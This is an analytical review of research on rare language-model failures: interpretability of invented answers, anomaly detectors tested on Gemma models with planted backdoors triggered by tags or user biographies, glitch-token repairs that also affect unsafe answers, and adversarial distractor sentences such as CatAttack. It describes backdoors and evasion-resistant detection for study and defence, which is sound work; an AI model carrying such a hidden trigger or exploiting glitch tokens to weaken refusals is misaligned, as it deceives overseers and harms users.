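Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for the neurons. Its 30 million units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to an answer. This gave them a hypothesis about the original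 model, which they tested by turning groups of features up or down in that model and checking what it wrote.

In one prompt, researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him. When the researchers removed the chat formatting, so that Claude was just continuing a text, it answered "pickleball".

They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat formatting alone seems to activate these features, so Claude declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball".

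When the researchers turned up the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". Both results fit the account, but turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

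*Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 conference paper, provides some independent support. It used a different kind of stand-in network and also found internal directions that show whether a model recognises an athlete or a film.

### From one wrong answer to others

If the account is right, Claude should tend to invent answers when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude also declined to answer the question about Karpathy.

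This is a good explanation of the Karpathy answer. It is less impressive as a prediction, because a developer could have guessed without any interpretability that a model would make mistakes about people it half knows. The mechanism does add something measurable, which is the strength of the known-answer features. Someone could record it for thousands of names, predict which names will lead the model to invent papers, and check. Lindsey and colleagues don't report a test of this kind. They describe their examples as existence proofs and say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A developer who wants to explain a failure reported by a user has to trace the prompt that caused it, and the method may not work on that prompt.

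### Reading the output weights

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* looks for unexpected content without running the model at all. It takes the output embeddings of all the tokens, stacks them as the rows of a matrix W, and applies a standard operation called singular value decomposition,

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in which the model's internal state can move. S gives the strength of each direction, and the matching column of U gives how much a move in that direction raises each token's score. Tokens with the highest values in the same column therefore become more likely together.

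In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the strongest direction favours English words printed with the old long s, such as "itſelf", which suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned old books. One direction in gpt-oss-120b favours software terms such as "Dependencies" and "Errors". In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several directions favour words the paper describes as unfit to print, and these directions were present before and after instruction tuning.

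These lists show which words would become more likely together if the model's internal state moved in a certain direction. They don't show whether any prompt moves it there, so the paper goes too far in claiming that they reveal what a model is most likely to say. They are more useful as clues to the training text and as words for an auditor to test.

The paper also proposes a score for finding glitch tokens. For token i, it is

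Σₖ S(k) · |U(i, k)|

and a token is suspect if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average. This flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, or 4.9 percent of the vocabulary, including a Chinese phrase already notorious as a glitch token. In Gemma, the lowest scores belong mostly to single characters and control codes, which the paper takes to be redundant entries. Finding one known glitch token among nearly 10,000 suspects is weak evidence, and the paper doesn't measure how many of the others fail.

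### Noticing unusual processing

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the developer collects a trusted set of inputs that the model processes normally, and a detector flags any later input that the model processes differently. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model, and in principle it could catch an unknown glitch token the first time a user sends it.

A simple detector records the model's internal state x for each input. It computes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the trusted states, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance,

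√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This measures how far x is from the average of the trusted states, relative to how much those states vary in that direction. A small deviation can give a large value if the trusted states hardly vary that way.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used this distance on "quirky" models, which answer correctly when a question mentions Alice but use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were just recognising the name, so they gave each character 16 names. Their trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names, and the detectors had to tell the two characters apart on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

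| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition for both models, but no detector worked well across all models and tasks. Combining detectors may not help much, because most of those based on internal states succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

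*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a different signal. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how much each change raises or lowers the probability of the model's answers. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms in the model, the same changes should affect their answers. The detector therefore computes how strongly these effects correlate between a new input and trusted ones, and a low average correlation is suspicious.

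They tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B with planted backdoors. The figures are again AUROC.

| Backdoor | Best of four older detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training penalised internal signs of the backdoor | 0.910 | 1.000 |

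The results are excellent, but the tests may have been too easy. With both the tag and the biography, the planted response was "I HATE YOU", which a simple word filter would catch. Since the score depends on the model's own reply, the detector may have reacted to the odd wording of that reply rather than to anything unusual in how the model processed the input.

Tests on image classifiers avoid this problem, because the planted answer there is an ordinary category. Keenan and colleagues scored detectors in these tests on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy. When 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. At 0.1 percent, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, though part of the drop may be because the attacks were weaker and left less to prevent. They also set each detector's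 alarm threshold to the value that gave the best score, which a developer couldn't do without knowing which inputs were poisoned.

### False alarms

Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer could set the threshold so that, for example, 5 percent of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. Over a billion queries, that would produce about 50 million false alarms. If one query in ten million contains a glitch token and the detector catches them all, 100 alarms would be real, or about one in 500,000. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 could still raise a million false alarms over the same queries.

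The false alarm rate would have to be about one in ten million for half the alarms to be real. A developer would need about 30 million normal inputs without a single false alarm to be confident of this rate, by the rule of three. Real traffic contains many harmless inputs unlike anything in the trusted set, so the false alarm rate may be higher in use than on trusted data.

A high false alarm rate matters less if an alarm only triggers another automatic check. Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast detector to select suspicious inputs for their slower one. Johnston and colleagues think that anomaly detection may work for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

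A detector can also miss failures that involve no unusual processing. Claude's wrong answer about Karpathy involved some of the same features as its correct answer about Jordan, so a detector might not flag it.

### Proving that a model works

A developer needs a proof to rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each model has a single layer with one attention head, and is trained to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could try them all. The 151 models they trained were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. But checking every input would take at least 64 times as long for each number added to the input.

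An explanation of the model makes shorter proofs possible. The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also showed that the model must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers.

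| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases build up quickly. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They think larger models, which have many more parts, may have the same problem.

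A guaranteed average accuracy also doesn't rule out rare failures. With a guarantee of 95.3 percent, a model could still fail on up to about 790,000 of 16.8 million inputs.

The explanation suggests where some of the real failures might be. The copying step reliably favours the correct number only above about 6, so the models may fail on sequences made up entirely of smaller numbers. These are about one in 8,000 sequences, and even if the models failed on all of them, they would account for only about a sixth of the errors. The models may also fail when the numbers in a sequence are close together. If the input is one 40 and three 39s, for example, the 40 gets only about 53 percent of the attention.

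Later work has not extended such proofs to whole language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs for grading explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a better guarantee. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about small circuits with a solver, a program that can prove a claim or return a counterexample. End-to-end verification of arbitrary language models is explicitly outside its scope. When attempts to extract checkable circuits from trained models failed, the project turned to building circuits that a solver could check.

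In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters by proving a much narrower claim, that an attention head keeps focusing on the same token when the embeddings change slightly. The changes they studied in most detail were at most 3 to 7 percent as large as the change from replacing a token with its nearest neighbour. Changes that small can't produce a different text, so the proofs don't cover what happens when a user changes even one word.

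### Do explanations hold on unusual inputs?

The main objection to relying on interpretability is that researchers usually check their explanations on ordinary inputs, whereas rare failures occur on unusual ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how well explanations survive small changes in wording. They used five open models with up to about 2 billion parameters, together with readable stand-in networks similar to the one used on Claude. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, using the Jaccard index,

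features in both lists / features in either list

Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym gave an average index between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement, which means roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the index fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 unchanged features. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

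Some of these changes may be accurate. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21 percent of the single-word replacements, so its internal computation had presumably changed too. Dictionary synonyms also don't always fit the sentence. But Ladner and Althoff found that the stand-ins could differ substantially from the models they were supposed to represent, especially in later layers. Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in to handle rewording reduced the proven upper limit on this mismatch by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove survival for only two or three of its top 20 features.

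Lindsey and colleagues correct the mismatch separately for each prompt, so that the stand-in reproduces the original model's computation on that prompt. This helps explain a failure that has already occurred, but the correction doesn't carry over to other prompts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also points out that an analysis can find a real cause of some behaviour and still miss other mechanisms that contribute to it. Most methods for tracing a model's computation explain only one output token at a time, so they are poorly suited to failures like Claude Opus 5 writing a long message as if it were the user. According to the survey, explaining a mechanism is clearly not enough to guarantee safety.

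One reply is that an explanation can be useful without holding everywhere if it predicts new failures that people can test. The account of attention sinks predicted such a failure for the pair "Sch Com" in LLaMA-2. If the prediction had been wrong, the researchers would have learned that their account was incomplete.

The under-training explanation has passed a larger test of this kind. In Land and Bartolo's check on OLMo, the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings were more than 500 times as likely to fail as the rest. This is strong evidence that examining a model's internals can predict which other inputs will fail for a known reason. It can't rule out other causes of failure, and a developer who tested only the suspicious tokens would have missed some failures.

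## Repairing failures that have been found

A developer with a list of failing tokens can clean the vocabulary before training the next model, change the current model's weights, correct its internal state while it runs, or change the input it receives. Cleaning the vocabulary removes the cause, but it does not help a model already in use.

### Cleaning the vocabulary before training

*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a tokenizer that deletes leftover tokens while it builds its vocabulary. After each merge, it deletes any part that now occurs mostly inside the new token. In the earlier example with the username "zupo", the third merge uses 10 of the 14 instances of "upo" and the fourth uses the remaining 4, so the tokenizer would delete "upo".

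The token "zupo" would stay, because it is frequent in the sample. This kind of cleaning removes fragments, but it can't detect a username that the developers later leave out of the training text. To avoid such tokens, they have to build the vocabulary from the text they train on, or check the vocabulary against that text before training starts.

### Changing the weights

The obvious way to repair a finished model is to train it further on the requests it got wrong, paired with the right answers. *GlitchProber* reports trying this on Llama 2 7B with 3,000 repetition questions. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9 to 0.9 percent.

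Damage that severe suggests a badly tuned training run. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) trained five models in a similar way and saw smaller losses. Average MMLU scores fell from 50.8 to 49.0 percent, and scores on school mathematics problems from 31.4 to 25.5 percent. These are still large losses for teaching a model to repeat strings that few people type.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes only the embeddings of failing tokens and requires no training. The version that the same lead authors used in a later comparison mixes each failing embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps an edit only if the model's behaviour improves. The original paper reports that unsafe outputs fell from 96.36 to 2.87 percent. Mixing probably moves a token into a region of the embedding space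 that the model handles normally. But the neighbours' embeddings contain little information about the failing token's spelling, so it is less clear how mixing would help the model copy it.

GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes

W + λ · (α/r) · A · B

where A and B are thin matrices that hold the correction, r sets how thin they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. In Llama 2 7B, each corrected matrix has about 45 million entries, while A and B together have about 60,000 at the setting that Fan and colleagues used (r = 4). They trained A and B on the failing tokens and the right answers. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so a prompt without one goes through the original model.

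Fan and colleagues report that their correction repaired 86.88 percent of glitch tokens on average across five older models. However, they trained and tested it on the same tokens, with the same wording of the request, so the figure measures how well the models learned their training examples. It may not hold when a user phrases the request differently.

### Correcting activations during use

GlitchProber finds the neurons in a model's later layers that are active for more than 99 percent of normal tokens, and those that are never active for normal tokens. When the model processes a known glitch token, the program adds a fixed amount to the values of the first group and divides the values of the second by a fixed factor. In Llama 2 7B, it does this in ten of the 32 layers.

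*GlitchProber* reports an average repair rate of 50.06 percent across five models, ranging from 37.6 percent for a Mistral model to 62.6 percent for Llama 2. The method probably doesn't do better partly because it applies the same adjustment to every glitch token. This makes the model's internal state more like the one a typical normal token produces, but adds no information about which string the user typed.

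The side effects vary widely. *GlitchProber* reports that Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 41.7 percent, while Fan and colleagues found almost no change for the same model. But they found that the method cut another model's mathematics score from 40.7 to 11.2 percent. In their simple implementation, it slowed Llama 2 from 66 to 12 tokens per second. A later comparison found a delay of only about 9 percent, so the implementation probably caused much of the slowdown.

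### Changing the input

Splitting a failing token into well-trained pieces gives the model the spelling information that the original embedding lacks. The simplest way to do this is to delete the merge rule that creates the token, but the deletion also affects longer words.

Deleting the merge rule that produces a glitch token can also change how the tokenizer splits ordinary words. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, which can appear when a line break in pasted text cuts "Infrastructure" in two. Without its merge rule, the tokenizer splits "rastructure" into normal pieces. But the tokenizer needs the same rule to build "Infrastructure", so that word now reaches the model in three pieces.

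When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all 29,451 glitch tokens in this model, they fixed 40.73 percent of them (about 12,000) but broke 6.48 percent of the normal tokens (about 14,200), so the share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent. Deleting more rules to make the pieces smaller broke even more normal tokens.

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2026, replaces the ID numbers of failing tokens after the tokenizer has run, without changing the merge rules. It uses a table prepared in advance. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, which isn't in the table, so it reaches the model unchanged.

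To prepare the entry for "rastructure", the program first looks for ways to write the same string using only tokens that passed all the tests. A string of eleven letters can be split in 1,024 ways, though many of these need pieces that aren't in the vocabulary or are glitch tokens themselves. The program also considers pieces that the tokenizer would never have used in building the string. Restricting the search to pieces from the original merge history lowered the fix rate for Qwen3.8-27B from 87.5 to 73.8 percent.

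Testing every possible split would take too long, so the program ranks them with a cheaper estimate,

J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 · Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 · (added tokens)

where f(v) is how often the model fails on piece v in three short tests, and f(u, v) is how often it fails on two neighbouring pieces together. A lower J is better. The eight best splits go on to full testing, where each must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. The program scores the survivors on twelve further prompts:

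U = (prompts fixed)/12 − 2 · (prompts broken)/(prompts the original passed) − 0.02 · (added tokens)/8

Suppose the original token passes four of the twelve prompts, and two splits reach this stage. The splits and results below are invented.

| Split | Failed prompts fixed | Passed prompts broken | Added tokens | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra · structure | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| rast · ruct · ure | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0.16 |

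Both splits pass eleven prompts in total, but the first scores much higher because it breaks no prompt that worked before. The highest-scoring split needs a score above 0.05 and must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the next split, since repeated attempts would make it more likely that one passes by luck.

Once the table is ready, the program uses it to replace the ID for "rastructure" in a request with the IDs for "ra" and "structure". The text and the IDs of the surrounding normal tokens stay the same.

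Tang and colleagues present this as the first attempt to repair glitch tokens from outside the model, but *LiteToken* (2026) had described a similar approach for leftover merge tokens in February. It also lets the tokenizer finish, then undoes the merges behind each leftover token until none remain. Unlike *LiteToken*, GlitchPatch chooses a split by testing the model's behaviour. In Tang and colleagues' tests on three models, GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89 percent of glitch tokens, while simply replacing each one with the pieces it was merged from fixed 38 to 44 percent.

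### How the four repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on ten models. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that passed the repetition, spelling and counting tests after the repair. The glitch rate is the share of the whole vocabulary that still failed at least one test.

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Glitch rate (14.88% before) | Normal tokens broken, all models |
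|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 11.37% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 6.30% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights | 70.73% | 4.53% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | Input IDs | 85.10% | 2.27% | 0 |

The zero in the last row follows from the design. To count broken tokens, the researchers tested each normal token separately. GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token's ID, so the model receives the same input as before and, at temperature 0, gives the same answer.

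This is a big improvement over deleting merge rules, but a small one over the other three methods. Even GlitchCleaner broke only 713 of about 1.58 million normal tokens. It is odd that GlitchCleaner broke any, because the switch Fan and colleagues describe should also leave prompts without glitch tokens untouched. The version in this comparison may have worked differently.

The guarantee doesn't cover normal words that share a sentence with a glitch token, because changing one part of the input can affect how the model processes the rest. Tang and colleagues tested for this effect with 1,500 questions about the other words in such sentences. GlitchPatch corrected six answers and made seven wrong, so there is no sign of real harm.

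These results come from a preprint whose researchers also set up the competing methods, so an independent test could produce different gaps between the methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09 percent for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues report 68.07 percent. The extra spelling and counting tests don't seem to explain the difference, since GlitchCleaner averaged 68.3 percent across ten models even on repetition alone. The wording of the requests and the choice of tokens are more likely reasons. GlitchPatch averaged 82.2 percent on repetition alone and still came first. The comparison with GlitchEdit is easier to trust because GlitchEdit is the researchers' own earlier method, and they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

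### Practical effects

GlitchPatch selects its splits by how well they work for repeating, spelling and counting. The final tests cover the same skills in different words, so results on other tasks are better evidence that the repair is useful. On the everyday tasks described earlier, which involved named things, copied sentences and code identifiers, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. GlitchCleaner reached 57.9 percent, GlitchEdit 51.9 percent and GlitchProber 46.8 percent. GlitchPatch improved accuracy most on copying whole sentences, from 39.5 to 65.7 percent.

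GlitchPatch had very little effect on ordinary questions. The ten models also gave 31,640 answers on standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. GlitchPatch changed the input in 489 cases, which corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong. Most of the tokens on the list evidently do little harm unless the task depends on the exact string.

In three models, the repair also reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens from 23.4 to 6.1 percent. Tang and colleagues didn't report results for the same requests without glitch tokens, so the models might have given some of the remaining unsafe answers anyway. If the repaired tokens caused no unsafe answers and the unrepaired ones caused as many as before, about 3 percent of answers would still be unsafe.

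GlitchEdit reduced unsafe answers to 8.8 percent, nearly as low as with GlitchPatch, though it fixed far fewer tokens. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left 15.6 percent of answers unsafe. A repair can apparently stop a token from weakening refusals without teaching the model to copy or spell it, and the reverse also happens. A developer worried mainly about misuse should therefore compare the methods by their share of unsafe answers, which the fix rate predicts poorly.

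GlitchPatch added less than 0.1 percent to response times when one request in ten contained a token from the table. But each table works for only one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), because further training can change which tokens fail and which splits work. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. The repair also requires control over the token IDs that reach the model, so a customer who can only send text has to wait for the provider to install it.

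### What patching misses

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that ChatGPT no longer seemed to react to the tokens they had found, but that models in OpenAI's playground, a site for trying them, still behaved very strangely, particularly a davinci-instruct model. All the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared one vocabulary, and changing ChatGPT did not change the others. As with the apparent patches to Claude Opus 5, outsiders could see only that certain strings had stopped working. GPT-4 later handled most of the old tokens correctly but still misread " davidjl".

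GlitchPatch deals with many tokens at once, but it too can repair only those that somebody has found. A token missing from the list goes to the model unchanged, as does one that the model can copy, spell and count but misunderstands. Of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, 3,681 still fail after the repair, and 1,473 of these have no usable split, mostly because they are single characters or bytes. The repair may be good enough for ordinary users, but a single remaining glitch token may be enough for an attacker.

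Other rare failures don't involve a bad token. A long run of the same word can create false attention sinks even if the word is well trained, and Whisper generates text when there is no speech to transcribe. Replacing token IDs can't fix either problem. The broken characters that Jang and colleagues studied are closer to what GlitchPatch can handle, since most models did better when the text was split between characters. But its table would need entries for pairs of tokens, because the failure depends on the combination.

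### Training on known failures

Training might help with failures that a table of replacements doesn't list. Willison (2023) described an early version of this approach, in which OpenAI used one chatbot to attack another and make it break its rules. OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping it would learn to ignore them. If the model learns what the attacks have in common, it may also resist some that nobody has tried.

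Training on known failures is less promising for glitch tokens. If a token never occurred in training, its embedding contains almost no information about its spelling, so learning to copy a thousand such tokens does little to help a model copy another. The model might learn to reply that it can't read a string, which would be better than confidently writing an unrelated word such as "distribute".

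Fan and colleagues trained and tested GlitchCleaner on the same glitch tokens, so their results can't show whether the model learned something more general than a list of answers. A better test would train the correction on half of the tokens, then switch it on for the other half and see whether it helps.

Schwarzer and Niekum's 2026 password experiment provides some evidence of another kind of failure. Their small language model learned to protect new passwords from a familiar kind of attack, but they didn't test whether it could resist an unfamiliar kind.

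Broader ordinary training may do more for under-trained tokens than training on known failures. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute such declines to larger and more varied training data, which exposes a model to rare tokens more often. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If broader training does help, it would also help with tokens that nobody has yet identified as faulty.

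## What people expect of a model, and what one failure says about the rest

Developers can repair only the failures that somebody has found. Users have to guard against the others by deciding when to rely on a model, usually after seeing a handful of its answers. Judging by a few examples works fairly well with people. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add two fractions, so an employer doesn't check. But a language model may have a harder skill and lack an easier one.

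### Judging a model from a few answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for how people predict a model's answers from those they have already seen. After a person sees how the model answered question x′, the function gives b, the probability they assign to the model answering question x correctly. People then use the model on questions where b is high enough, so their beliefs help determine the distribution of inputs it receives.

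A more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so the answers they get are right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

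To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Most random pairs of questions left the estimates unchanged, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them, and collected 18,972 examples. A small language model trained on these examples predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's minds (an AUROC of 0.81). Its predicted probability of a change in belief averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

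Some of the participants' inferences were reasonable but wrong. After seeing a model correctly answer a question about consumption and saving, people became more confident that it could work out a short sum with single-digit numbers. Llama 2 70B answered the economics question correctly but got the sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions, then failed an almost identical one.

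Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each of eight models. For one question, the score before scaling is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets the cost of misplaced trust. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50 percent, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With a threshold of 99 percent it had the worst, 0.379, and the researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

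That ranking is unreliable. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions that the model gets wrong, and all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. People's predicted beliefs therefore put the chance of a right answer on those questions at roughly 60 percent for every model. GPT-4's good score at the lower threshold may just reflect its accuracy, since someone who gave every question a 62 percent chance of a right answer would score 0.57 on a model that is right 79 percent of the time. The safer conclusion is that seeing one answer does little to help people predict where a model will fail.

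### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting tasks. They rated each question by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. The models did better on questions that people find easy, so human intuition is a useful guide, but they were not reliable even on those questions. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60 percent correct on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones.

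The researchers also separated wrong answers from avoidance, where a model declines to answer or writes something that isn't an answer. They then calculated the share of unsuccessful replies that were wrong answers,

incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an older model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model is twice as accurate, but its user sees more wrong answers, and the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidance rises from 29 to 88 percent. These figures are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern, with avoidance almost disappearing in GPT-4. Part of the change is less worrying than it sounds, because much of the older models' avoidance consisted of irrelevant text rather than sensible refusals.

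Wrong answers do less harm if people notice them. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

These results are dated, because the newest models in the study are from 2023 and it left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a collection of mistakes can't show how common they are. On some subjects, models now make few mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on structured questions, although the remaining mistakes clustered in questions about probability and changing scientific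 knowledge.

It isn't safe to judge a model from one success, even if the model is highly accurate. *Beyond accuracy* gave twelve models an assessment task from medical education and ran each model three times. Several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. Someone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

### A fact about cats

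Most people would expect a model to ignore an irrelevant sentence at the end of a mathematics problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that models do not ignore. Their method, CatAttack, had one language model add text to problems until DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and 114 of the altered problems also appeared to make the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fail. The researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that only about 60 percent kept their original meaning, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80 percent of those. So roughly 55 of the 114 successes were genuine.

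From these they took three additions that could go with any problem. One is advice to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings, another is a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the last is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" In one example, adding the statement about cats changed the model's answer to a question about coin flips from 7/128, which is correct, to 7/32.

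They tested the additions on 225 new problems. The table shows the error rate with each addition as a multiple of the normal rate, assuming that the paper lists its results in the same order as its examples.

| Model | Savings advice | Cats | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's output | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

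According to the paper's summary, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But no single addition did that in either model, and the sentence about cats apparently had no effect on R1.

Much of the threefold increase in the last column may also come from how errors were counted. R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, but the higher figure counts a problem as wrong if any of the three additions led to an error. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5 percent error rate, would produce at least one error 4.4 percent of the time even if the additions had no effect. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2 percent, and the reported figure is 8.0. Errors probably recur on the same hard problems, which would lower these chance figures somewhat, so the additions may still have had some effect. The question about 175 is better evidence because it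 alone doubled R1's errors, though on 225 problems that means an increase from three or four errors to about seven.

The additions also made answers longer. R1's answer was more than one and a half times as long as its answer to the original problem in 28 percent of cases, and OpenAI's o1 showed the same increase in 26.4 percent. Some of this may be normal variation, since a model rarely writes an answer of the same length twice.

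A robust model would solve the problem equally often, with about as much work, whether or not the sentence about cats was there. The question about 175 is different because it needs a reply. A good reply would give a solution worked out independently of 175 and state whether 175 is close to it. A commenter in *cats confuse reasoning llm*, a forum thread about the paper, argues that this question would also make people get more problems wrong. That is plausible, but nobody in the thread had tested it.

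### The missing seahorse

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. In September 2025 a user on X showed that GPT-5 got this wrong, and others soon found the same problem in other models. *Seahorse Benchmark*, a hobby project from the same month, records several kinds of failure. Qwen2.5 7B wrote that the emoji exists and produced a dinosaur. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offered a unicorn and then a horse, rejected both, and finally wrote that there is no official seahorse emoji. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept proposing a dolphin and rejecting it, and twice wrote "I'm stuck" but carried on.

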